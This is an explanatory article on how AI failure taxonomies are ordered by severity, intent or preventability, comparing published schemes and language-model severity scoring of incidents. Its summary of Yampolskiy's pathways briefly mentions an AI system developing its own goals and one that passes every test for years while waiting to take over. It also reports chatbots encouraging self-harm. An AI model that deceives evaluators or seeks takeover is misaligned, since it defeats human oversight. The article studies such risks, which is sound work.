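# Ordering AI failure taxonomies by severity, intent or tractability of prevention

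## What is an AI failure taxonomy, and what does it mean to order one?

An AI failure taxonomy sorts the ways AI systems go wrong or do harm into categories, with rules for placing cases in them. Researchers, regulators, companies and the editors of public incident databases write them. Some cover events that have already happened, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, and others cover risks that may never happen, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help. Many taxonomies sort first by how bad the harm is, others by whether anyone meant it or what caused it, and a few by how easily someone could have prevented it. The choice matters in practice because regulators and funders who work down a list from the top will spend most of their attention on whatever comes first.

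### One failure and the words for it

A hypothetical hospital uses a machine-learning model for triage, ranking patients who arrive in its emergency department by urgency. When a blood test is missing, the software fills in the average value for patients of that age. A 58-year-old woman arrives with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone has drawn her blood. The model scores her as low urgency, she waits five hours, and she dies.

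The gap-filling rule is the *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. It had been in the software for months before the woman arrived. The low score is the *failure*, an event in which an AI system, or the people using it, produces a result that someone with a stake in it did not want. Her death is the *harm*. The whole episode is an *incident* once somebody records it. If a nurse had noticed the woman's grey skin, ignored the score and called a doctor, the same hazard and failure would have ended in a *near miss*.

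Sources define hazards and incidents differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies safety engineers' usage to advanced AI, separating a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm). The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm and classes near misses under "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines an incident more widely, as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The medical definition in the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) is wider still, covering any deviation from usual care that injures a patient or poses a risk of harm, including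 hazards.

These differences change the counts. Suppose that in one year the gap-filling rule leads to one death, three long waits that injure nobody, and twenty low scores that nurses overrule in time. An analyst who follows the OECD counts one incident and 23 hazards, while one who follows WHO counts 24 incidents and could add the rule itself as another. An editor at the AI Incident Database counts somewhere between the two, depending on how close to harm an event must come to qualify as "near harm". Emergency medicine has a name for the three long waits. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of ambulance care for children, uses "no harm incident" for an event that reached the patient and did no damage, and "near miss" for one that never reached the patient.

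Counting AI incidents also requires deciding where one ends and another begins. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents from public collections, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. It counts separate occurrences of the same kind as separate incidents, and does the same when different actors cause the same harm. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate whereas a wrong merge erases an incident. This is sensible, though it raises totals. The count is also debatable in some cases. If twelve hospitals run the same triage model and a patient dies at each, there are twelve incidents if the hospitals are the actors, but there may be only one long episode if the vendor is. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

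### Trees and facets

Most people picture a taxonomy as a tree that splits all the cases by one characteristic, then splits each branch by another. Library science calls such a characteristic a *facet*. Hudon's encyclopedia entry, *Facet*, cites a dictionary definition of facets as categories "into which something can be simultaneously classified". The sepsis death has a severity, a cause and a state of mind behind it all at once, but a tree has to put one of these first.

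A taxonomy ordered first by severity puts an unintended death under "fatal", along with every other death, including murders planned with a chatbot's help. If intent comes first, the same case goes under "unintended" with misspelt names and wrong train times. Three facets can be nested in six orders (3 × 2 × 1), and five can be nested in 120.

In a tree, every case has one place, the branch counts add up to the total, and readers can remember the few names at the top. But a tree is less convenient for readers who care about a facet low in it. For example, an engineer who wants every failure caused by missing data has to search all the branches and collect the cases by hand.

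In a faceted scheme, a coder records a value for every case on every facet, and no facet has priority. Hjørland's *Facet analysis* compares the method to Meccano, the construction toy, because users build a class from parts when they need it, whereas an older "enumerative" scheme lists every class in advance. An analyst can search for "fatal, unintended, missing data" and later sort the same records by preventability. Some health registries already work like this. The one in *Analysis of Patient Safety Incidents in Primary Care* has a six-step severity scale, from a near miss up to death or near-death, and a separate item for preventability.

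A flexible taxonomy takes more work to apply, because somebody has to fill in every field, even when nobody knows the answer. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the full database.

Facets don't remove the ordering problem, because a printed report or web page still has to put one facet first. Librarians call this choice the citation order. The classification theorist Mills, whose work Hjørland discusses, thought it rash to call any one order better than all the others and recommended a "helpful" one. Hjørland objects that this tradition offers no way to find out by observation which order helps a given group with a given task. The same objection applies to ordering AI failures.

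### Classifying and ranking

"Ordered by severity" can mean that a taxonomy divides failures first by severity, with fatal failures in one category and merely costly ones in another, or that it lists them with the worst at the top. An author needs only a rule for telling categories apart to divide failures, but ranking them also takes a scale on which some values are higher than others and a way of handling ties.

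Failures can be ranked by severity, more or less, but intent has no built-in order because deliberate and accidental acts differ in kind. Anyone who lists deliberate acts first has added a judgement, for instance that malice deserves attention before carelessness.

Four invented cases show how much depends on the choice. The triage death is one of them.

| Case | Harm | What people meant or knew | What prevention would have taken |
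|---|---|---|---|
| **Triage:** a model gives a sepsis patient a low score | One death | Nobody aimed at harm; hospital managers knew that nobody had tested the gap-filling rule | A few weeks of work on the software and a new rule for staff |
| **Fraud:** a thief clones a grandson's voice and a pensioner sends money | €20,000 | The thief aimed at the loss | A bank hold on payments to new recipients, which stops about a third of such transfers |
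| **Chatbot:** a city's chatbot gives the wrong permit deadline and 3,000 residents each pay a €40 late fee | €120,000 in total | Nobody aimed at the error or knew of it | An hour to correct one date |
| **Blackout:** several firms' AI trading agents react to one another and a region loses power | Eleven deaths | Nobody aimed at the outcome or foresaw it | Years of joint testing by competing firms |

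Sorted three ways, with "aimed at harm" above "knew of a risk" and both above "did not know", the cases come out like this:

| Place | By severity | By intent | By ease of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blackout | Fraud | Chatbot |
| 2 | Triage | Triage | Triage |
| 3 | Chatbot | Blackout and chatbot (tied) | Fraud |
| 4 | Fraud | | Blackout |

Each list has a different case at the top, and the blackout is first on one list and last on another. The triage death is second on every list, so a committee that dealt only with the top entry would never reach it.

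The chatbot ranks above the fraud on severity only if we add up the 3,000 small fees. The fraud against the pensioner would rank higher if we compared the loss to each victim. The fraud's first place on intent depends on how "failure" is defined, because the voice-cloning software did exactly what the thief wanted. A taxonomy that limits the word to malfunctions would leave the fraud out, and the triage case would then come first.

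### Severity and expected harm

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. Expected harm also accounts for how likely it is, and in the simplest version is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a blackout like the one above, with eleven deaths, happens once in twenty years. Its expected harm is eleven divided by twenty, or 0.55 deaths a year. Suppose also that the triage model, across all the hospitals that run it, misses four patients a year who then die. Its expected harm is four deaths a year, about seven times that of the blackout, even though a single blackout kills eleven times as many people as a single triage failure.

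Official definitions of risk tend to name probability and severity without saying how to combine them. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. "Combination" need not mean multiplication, and there is a case for keeping the two numbers separate. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 4,000 deaths gives four expected deaths a year, the same as the triage model, but few governments would treat the two as equal. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets": what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Such a list lets readers distinguish rare disasters from steady losses.

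Expected harm also applies to a kind of event, not to a single recorded incident. The woman in the emergency department has already died, so there is no longer a probability to estimate for her death. An analyst can rank past incidents by severity from their records alone, but to rank them by expected harm, the analyst must assign each one to a class and estimate how often that class will recur.

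### Preventability and tractability

Preventability is whether someone could have avoided a given failure, and how difficult that would have been. People usually judge this afterwards, and they don't agree on the test. Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues (2012), in *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, reviewed 127 medical publications and sorted the 132 definitions they found into seven types. The most common type, with 58 definitions, was harm with an identifiable cause that someone could have changed. Another 22 definitions counted harm as preventable if staff had departed from a guideline, and eight counted all harm as preventable. The sepsis death easily passes the test of a changeable cause, but it fails the guideline test if no guideline covered missing blood tests, even if the flaw looks obvious now. Nabhan and colleagues treat hindsight bias as the major threat to such judgements,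 since a reviewer who knows the outcome finds the cause easy to spot.

Tractability is how much a given amount of money, time or effort would reduce a future risk. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours for people choosing what to work on, measures it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. The framework scores tractability separately from the size of the problem.

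A failure can be highly preventable while the risk behind it is barely tractable. A few weeks of work would have saved the woman with sepsis. But each such repair fixes only one kind of error, and if models misjudge unusual patients in thousands of different ways, doubling the effort may hardly reduce the yearly total. In the fraud case, the risk is more tractable than the individual failure was preventable. A bank hold that stops a third of such transfers would probably not have saved this pensioner, but it cuts pensioners' total losses by a third, perhaps quite cheaply.

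How broadly a category is defined also affects its rank, so whoever defines the categories partly determines the order before anyone makes an estimate. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. For example, "missing blood tests in triage software" looks much easier to fix than "errors in medical AI".

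### What people use a taxonomy for

People use these taxonomies for at least four purposes: counting failures, assigning duties, choosing defences and allocating money. Sidhu and colleagues point out that rival taxonomies cause less harm than rival definitions. A legal definition determines who owes what to whom, so jurisdictions eventually have to reconcile theirs. A database can use several taxonomies at once because they answer different questions, as the four purposes above show.

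To count AI failures, a coder needs categories that don't overlap and can be applied from a news story. A story will normally mention that someone died but may not report what the hospital's managers knew, which is a reason to split by severity before intent. Even then, the totals are undercounts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the under-reporting of AI harms as systemic and treats database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

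The size of the loss is not enough to assign duties. To decide what the thief, the bank and the maker of the voice-cloning software each owe the pensioner, lawmakers also need to know who did what, and what each of them knew.

Engineers choosing defences want to group cases that share a remedy, and severity is a poor guide for doing so. Hjørland quotes John Stuart Mill's similar objection to Linnaeus, who grouped plants by their number of stamens and pistils. Mill said the plants in such a group seldom have anything else in common. "Fatal AI failures" is much the same kind of group. The sepsis case and the blackout both involved deaths, but almost no remedy would apply to both.

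Deciding how to spend money requires combining two of the quantities above. Suppose a million euros would remove a tenth of the yearly triage deaths but only a twentieth of the blackout risk. It would then prevent 0.4 expected deaths a year in hospitals and about 0.03 on the power grid. The chatbot is easier to fix than either, but fixing it would save no lives. A funder who wants to save lives would start with the triage model, which was the only one of the four cases that didn't top any of the three lists.

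## Which organising principles do the published taxonomies use?

Most published AI taxonomies sort failures by their cause or by the kind of harm they did. Hardly any record how preventable the failures were. The best-known series of related taxonomies starts with a small grid from 2015 and leads to a database of 1,725 AI risks that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. Only one work in that series, from 2019, includes a scale for preventability, and the later works don't use it.

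### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which later authors usually date to a 2016 workshop, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and timing. The cause can be someone's intent ("on purpose"), poor design ("by mistake"), something in the system's surroundings ("environment"), or the system's changes to itself ("independently"). Each can occur before or after deployment, which makes eight pathways. The examples below are all his.

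| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or tester sabotages the software | A hacker flips a sign in the system's objective, so that it tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | Developers give the system goals that don't match human values | A user gives a badly thought-out command |
| Environment | People run a complete AI system that they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
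| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while it waits to take over |

The triage death would go under "by mistake, before deployment", and the voice-cloning fraud under "on purpose, after deployment". The blackout is harder to place. Yampolskiy puts groups of AI systems that are each safe alone but dangerous together under "independently". But he defines that column as changes a system makes to itself, and the trading agents only reacted to one another. He accepts that most problems fit several cells, and put each one where he thought it was most likely to occur.

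The grid doesn't classify systems by severity. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), it is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, however likely or harmful. Yampolskiy describes a spectrum from completely benign systems to completely evil ones, with technological unemployment as a mild danger, but the grid doesn't record where a system falls on that spectrum.

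He still ranks the causes. He calls AI deliberately made malevolent the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, and he repeated this a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). He argues that a designer who wants to do harm can build in every other kind of flaw, so the deliberate category contains the dangers of all the rest. He also thought very little could be done about it until the law treated creating such systems as a crime.

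The argument holds only for the worst case. A malicious designer could build any flaw that a careless one could, but malicious designers may be fewer, less skilled or have less computing power, and expected harm depends on all three. The ranking also relies on severity ("most dangerous") and tractability ("hardest to defend against"). The grid records neither, so readers can't check the ranking against the cases in the cells.

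### Scott and Yampolskiy's four scales

Yampolskiy's pathways mostly concern hypothetical systems. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) covers failures that had already happened. It replaces the grid with four scales and gives each case a short code on every scale. Scott and Yampolskiy wanted to include carelessness, which they found missing from Neumann and Parker's 1989 classification of computer misuse. They objected that the word "misuse" implies a deliberate act.

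Their scale for *consequences* records the kind of harm (physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural) and whether it fell on individuals, corporations or communities, but not how severe it was. Physical harm covers everything from inconvenience to death, and "individuals" can mean one person or all of humanity. A robot vacuum cleaner that spread dog faeces all over a house has the same physical-harm code as a car that killed a pedestrian.

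The scale for *agency* measures how far humans intended the failure:

- **Accidental:** nobody foresaw it, and nobody could reasonably have done so.
- **Negligent:** nobody foresaw it, but somebody could have, and perhaps should have.
- **Intentional:** somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, possibly hoping for a milder effect.
- **Malicious:** somebody set out to do harm, whether or not the harm that followed was the one they wanted.

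This list has no level in the middle for a risk that somebody saw and took anyway. The hospital managers in the triage case knew that nobody had tested the gap-filling rule. If they also foresaw that it might misjudge a patient, the death was neither unforeseen nor deliberate. A lawyer might call taking such a risk recklessness, though Scott and Yampolskiy warn against reading legal meanings into their labels.

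The *preventability* scale has four steps: trivially preventable, preventable with some difficulty, preventable with great difficulty, and unpreventable. The paper does not define these labels, so a coder has to decide where "some" difficulty becomes "great".

The scale for *lifecycle stage* records when the failure entered the product. Scott and Yampolskiy add the original concept ("was it a good idea to do this in the first place?") and decommissioning to the usual stages of design, development, testing and operation. They cite a common claim that an error costs ten times as much to fix at each stage as at the one before. At that rate, fixing a design error during operation would cost a thousand times as much as fixing it during design. If the claim holds for AI systems at all, the stage would be a rough guide to the cost of prevention.

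Here is how they coded two fatal car crashes.

| | Uber | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The software dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm, after too many reactions to real false alarms had made the ride jerky | The car crashed after asking the driver to take over |
| Consequences | Physical, to individuals | Physical, to individuals; financial, to a corporation |
| Agency | Negligent | Accidental |
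| Preventability | With some difficulty | With great difficulty |
| Stage | Testing | Development |

Scott and Yampolskiy don't explain why they coded one crash as negligent and the other as accidental. One could easily argue that the Tesla crash was foreseeable too, since a driver who has stopped watching the road may well respond late to a request for help. Accepting that argument would change the crash's agency code and perhaps its preventability code. They acknowledge in general terms "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in how they classified preventability and agency, but they report no test in which two people coded the same cases separately.

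Some of the variability comes from the definitions. Scott and Yampolskiy call agency and preventability independent, but they define an accidental failure as one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and it's hard to see how such a failure could be trivial to prevent. They nevertheless code a typo that made a game's computer opponent too easy to beat as both accidental and trivial to prevent. Routine testing catches errors nobody had thought of, which could justify using both codes, but then "foresee" refers to the particular typo and "prevent" to typos in general.

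A more serious problem is that the scale doesn't specify who would do the preventing. Scott and Yampolskiy code Chinese censorship of the Tiananmen Square massacre as intentional and trivially preventable, presumably because the censors could have refrained. They code fake news and deepfake videos as malicious and unpreventable, although the people who make deepfakes could refrain just as easily. They seem to have judged the first case from the operator's point of view and the second from everybody else's. They code the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films as preventable with great difficulty, which ranks it as more preventable than deepfakes.

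Scott and Yampolskiy give preventability codes to 43 reported failures or small groups of failures. Counting those codes gives eight entries that were trivially preventable, 21 preventable with some difficulty, 12 preventable with great difficulty, and two unpreventable. About two-thirds are therefore in the two easier grades. This is only weak support for putting preventability first, because the cases may not be representative and the codes may not be reliable. Scott and Yampolskiy chose the cases themselves, mostly from news stories of 2016 to 2019, and judged each one knowing how it had turned out. They also don't recommend how to deal with the failures in each category, so the paper doesn't show whether the preventability codes would help anyone choose a defence.

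### How the MIT AI Risk Repository was built

Yampolskiy's original grid was the starting point for a more prominent taxonomy of causes in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The paper, published in the journal *Patterns*, also includes a taxonomy of hazards and harms.

The AI Risk Repository collects existing taxonomies. A search in April 2024, checks of reference lists and questions to experts produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened them with software that learned from their decisions and moved the records most likely to be relevant to the front, so they could stop after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and the public had suggested another 122 by December 2025, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the newest additions include a taxonomy of generative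 AI failures that Li and colleagues based on 499 publicly reported incidents.

The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from the 74 documents, keeping the original wording where they could, and ended up with 1,725 entries. To sort the entries, they coded a sample using an existing taxonomy, revised the taxonomy wherever entries didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing.

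A single taxonomy was not enough because the documents described risks in two different ways. Some described how, when or why a risk might arise, with little about the specific harm, while others listed specific harms without exploring their causes. The harms didn't fit into the causal categories, and those categories were too broad to identify a risk by themselves. In the invented cases, "caused by an AI system, unintentionally, after deployment" could describe both the triage death and the wrong permit deadline, while "false information" could cover both the permit deadline and a propaganda campaign. Slattery and colleagues therefore placed each risk in both taxonomies wherever its description allowed.

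### The causal taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's grid because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited. But its four causes combined two questions, what caused the harm and whether it was intended. "On purpose" means that a human intended harm, while "independently" means that an AI system acted by itself, whether or not it was pursuing the harmful result. After three rounds of revision, Slattery and colleagues had separated the two questions into *entity* and *intent*, and kept *timing* as a third facet. A coder can now record that an AI system caused a harm intentionally, which had no cell of its own in the grid. The revised taxonomy has no separate column for the environment.

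The table gives the definitions from the paper and the shares from Slattery and colleagues' supplement. The coders could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way.

| Facet | Value | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "caused by a decision or action made by humans" | 38% |
| | AI | "caused by a decision or action made by an AI system" | 42% |
| | Other | Arises from human-AI interaction, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified | 20% |
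| Intent | Intentional | "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| | Unintentional | "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | 35% |
| | Other | The source doesn't make the intent clear | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | "occurs before the AI is deployed" | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | "occurs after the AI model has been trained and deployed" | 62% |
| | Other | Occurs in both phases, or the source gives no clear time | 25% |

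"Expected" covers more outcomes than "aimed at". A company that automates its call centre to save money might expect its staff to lose their jobs without wanting that to happen. Read literally, the definition counts those job losses as intentional harm.

The coders recorded how each document presented a risk and avoided inferring intent, so the even split between intentional and unintentional risks describes what people have written. It doesn't show that malice and accident contribute equally to the danger from AI. The shares also depend on how finely an author divides a topic, since each subcategory counts as a separate risk. For instance, risks from several AI systems interacting make up 3% of the entries, although only five documents (7%) mention them, and one of the five covers nothing else. Competition between developers makes up 1% of the entries but appears in 21% of the documents.

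The three facets allow 27 combinations, and two of these cover about a third of the risks. Harms that humans cause intentionally after deployment account for 18%, and harms that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment account for 14%. These two combinations correspond roughly to misuse and malfunction, which are also prominent in the groupings of Google DeepMind and the International AI Safety Report.

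### The domain taxonomy

For hazards and harms, the starting point was a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Many entries didn't fit because they concerned failures of the AI system itself, attacks on its security, or competition and weak governance among the people building it. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
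|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |

The domains overlap, so the coders put any risk that fitted several under the most relevant one. The median document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. This is perhaps the best argument for combining the documents, because a company that used one typical framework as a checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

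The repository is less useful for setting priorities. Slattery and colleagues write that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of risks, and call for others to assess both. One person coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would assign the same codes.

They still suggest that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to choose interventions, for example by meeting human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. This assumes that the remedy lies with whoever caused the harm, but it often lies elsewhere. In the triage case, the AI system produced the low score, but requiring nurses to reassess any patient without a blood test might have saved the woman. The number of entries under "human" or "AI" also doesn't indicate how much either remedy would achieve.

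### Several taxonomies in one database

The editors of the AI Incident Database include taxonomies of both causes and harms. Its *List of taxonomies* has three entries. One is a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Another, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records technical causes, and the third combines the two MIT taxonomies. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database works on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

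That is a good reason to keep more than one scheme, though it leaves the coverage patchy. Contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies, and the database's editors don't commit to completing them.

Simon Mylius automatically classified 988 incidents under the MIT scheme. The AI Incident Database lists 560 of these as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as other (1%). In the risk literature, intent was unclear for 30% of entries. Intent may be easier to judge in real events, because they involve identifiable people who did particular things. But news reports often leave out what those people knew, so the 1% figure may also be low because the automatic method chose an answer where a careful human would have left the question open.

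The share of cases attributed to AI systems also rises, from 42% of the risks to 71% of the incidents. Some of this increase is probably a selection effect, because the database includes only events in which an AI system is implicated.

### Nine schemes compared

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, a survey by Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), describes several more general-purpose schemes. One, published in 2024, grew out of AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 2,200 incidents, and divides harms into nine categories and 69 subcategories. IBM's AI risk atlas sorts risks by where they originate, such as in training data or in a model's output. The table lists these two alongside the schemes already described.

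| Scheme | Year | What it classifies | First facet | Other facets | Severity coded? | Preventability coded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 2015 | Ways AI systems become dangerous | Cause, including intent | Timing | No | No |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | 2019 | AI failures | Kind of consequence and who bears it | Agency, preventability, lifecycle stage | No | Yes, in four steps |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 2022 | Risks from language models | Area of risk | Subcategories of each area | No | No |
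| CSET harm framework | 2023 | Harms in AI incidents | Tangible or intangible harm | Actual or potential harm, category of harm | Partly: separates actual from potential harm | No |
| GMF | 2023 | AI incidents | Goal of the system | Technology, technical failure | No | No |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | 2024 | Harms from AI and automation | Kind of harm | Subcategories of each kind | No | No |
| IBM AI risk atlas | 2025 | AI risks | Where the risk originates | Individual risks under each origin | No | No |
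| MIT causal taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | 2026 | AI risks in published frameworks | Entity | Intent, timing | No | No |
| MIT domain taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | 2026 | AI risks in published frameworks | Kind of hazard or harm | Subdomains | No | No |

Five of the nine taxonomies sort first by some version of the type of harm or risk, three by cause or origin, and GMF by the system's purpose. Only Yampolskiy's grid includes intent in its first facet, as one of several causes listed in the columns.

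None of the nine schemes has a graded scale for how bad a harm was. Categories such as "physical" or "financial" identify the kind of loss but not its severity, since a bankruptcy can be worse than a bruise. CSET's scheme comes closest because it separates harms that have happened from harms that might, and a harm that has happened is usually more serious than the same harm that only might.

Preventability appears in one of the nine schemes and comes first in none. On a strict reading of the table, severity appears in none, but it is well established outside the research literature. Sidhu and colleagues note, for example, that the EU AI Act sets shorter reporting deadlines for some kinds of serious incident than for others. If such uses are counted, preventability is the rarest of the principles.

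Part of the explanation is that a coder can usually identify the kind of harm from a news report, whereas judging preventability requires estimating what would have happened if a particular person had acted differently, and how burdensome that would have been. Large collections also depend on what their sources recorded. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as other authors had presented them, and authors who list risks seldom rate how preventable each one is. But difficulty can't be the full explanation, because some health registries do record preventability.

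## How is severity ranked, and how reliable are the rankings?

None of the nine schemes grades how bad a harm was, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* does. It uses a language model to score the events in the AI Incident Database on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so that anyone can sort them by severity. The scores are probably good enough to tell a disaster from a nuisance. They are much less useful for comparing one kind of harm with another, and an event that nearly killed people can get the lowest score.

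### Why start with severity?

The US standards agency NIST tells organisations to triage AI risks because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites this guidance when introducing its survey of 272 experts.

Sorting by severity also keeps large disasters from being lost among minor incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, mention the two crashes of Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which involved an automated flight-control system and killed 346 people. A plain count of incidents would list the crashes as one or two entries, the same as one or two wrong permit deadlines.

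*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a search of the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 12 matching incidents, which the paper estimates covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the incidents concerned individual people. Three were composite reports, including one about OpenAI's figures for its own users, and presumably account for nearly all of those conversations.

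Outcomes are also easier to establish than motives. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They considered 27 possible criteria, and kept severity but rejected intent, partly because the people who first handle an incident can rarely determine it.

Ranking failures by severity doesn't remove all causal disputes, because someone still has to decide whether an AI system contributed to the harm. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. The case did not meet them, however deadly the plot might have been, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

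### The CSET AI Harm Framework

The tracker's scale derives from the CSET AI Harm Framework, which Hoffmann and Frase developed after CSET's annotators had coded about 100 incidents. Under the framework, an AI harm requires an AI system, a person, place or thing that was or could have been harmed, and a direct link between the two. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car qualifies because the car's model was poor at recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. A driverless train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

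*Tangible* harm is harm that outsiders can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income. *Intangible* harm is harm that they can't observe directly, such as the distress of a child who has watched a violent video. One failure can cause both. A Dutch tax-office system for detecting welfare fraud singled out immigrants (intangible) and wrongly accused thousands of families, pushing many into debt (tangible).

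The framework also separates realised harm (a "harm event") from potential harm (a "harm issue"). A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent.

CSET's annotators agreed most consistently about deaths, and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. For example, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, and others would say it caused the referee emotional distress. When Hoffmann and Frase applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, they stopped separating realised from potential intangible harms, because the distinction was too unclear and the reports had too little detail. They left severity and spread (how widely a harm reaches) for future work.

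### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, added the missing grades. His scale has five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. Five kinds are tangible (injury or death, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment), and five are intangible (toxic content, discrimination, and harm to privacy, to democratic norms and to human or civil rights). MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, has published the definitions that the expert survey adapted from this scale. Four of the ten columns look like this:

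| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
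| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

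Of the four invented cases from the start, the triage death and the blackout score 3 on this scale, and the fraud and the chatbot error score 2.

The financial loss column has a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* closes the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the tracker, which now covers 13 kinds of harm. The tracker rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

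### How a language model assigns the scores

Mylius's tool processes each incident in two steps. First, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model reads the reports, summarises them, lists the harms and classifies the incident under the MIT taxonomies. Then, in a separate request, the model receives structured information about those harms and rates each one. Mylius kept the commentary in the original reports out of the second step because it had contributed to wrong scores. But if the model misses a harm in the first step, that harm can't get a score in the second.

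Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. This is a large error on a five-level scale, because for physical harm one point can separate injury from death, and two points injury from mass death. A few ratings were further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. Disagreements were more common for kinds of harm without numerical thresholds. Mylius described the checks as preliminary and the trends in the data as illustrative.

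A later pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the models with experts more carefully. Two experts independently rated ten incidents for all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0.31 counts as "fair" under the usual convention, the third-lowest of six grades. The experts then discussed their differences and settled on joint answers. Several of the eight language models matched these joint answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other.

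Two people with the same reports and instructions often disagreed, so a model could equal them and still be unreliable. The comparison may also favour the models, because joint answers should contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt. However, kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. Most incidents cause no harm of most kinds, so the kappa of 0.31 may understate how well the experts agreed.

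A single model's answers can also be inconsistent. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three best models at rating severity, but it had the lowest self-consistency across all five of the study's classification tasks, at 69%. Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 94%.

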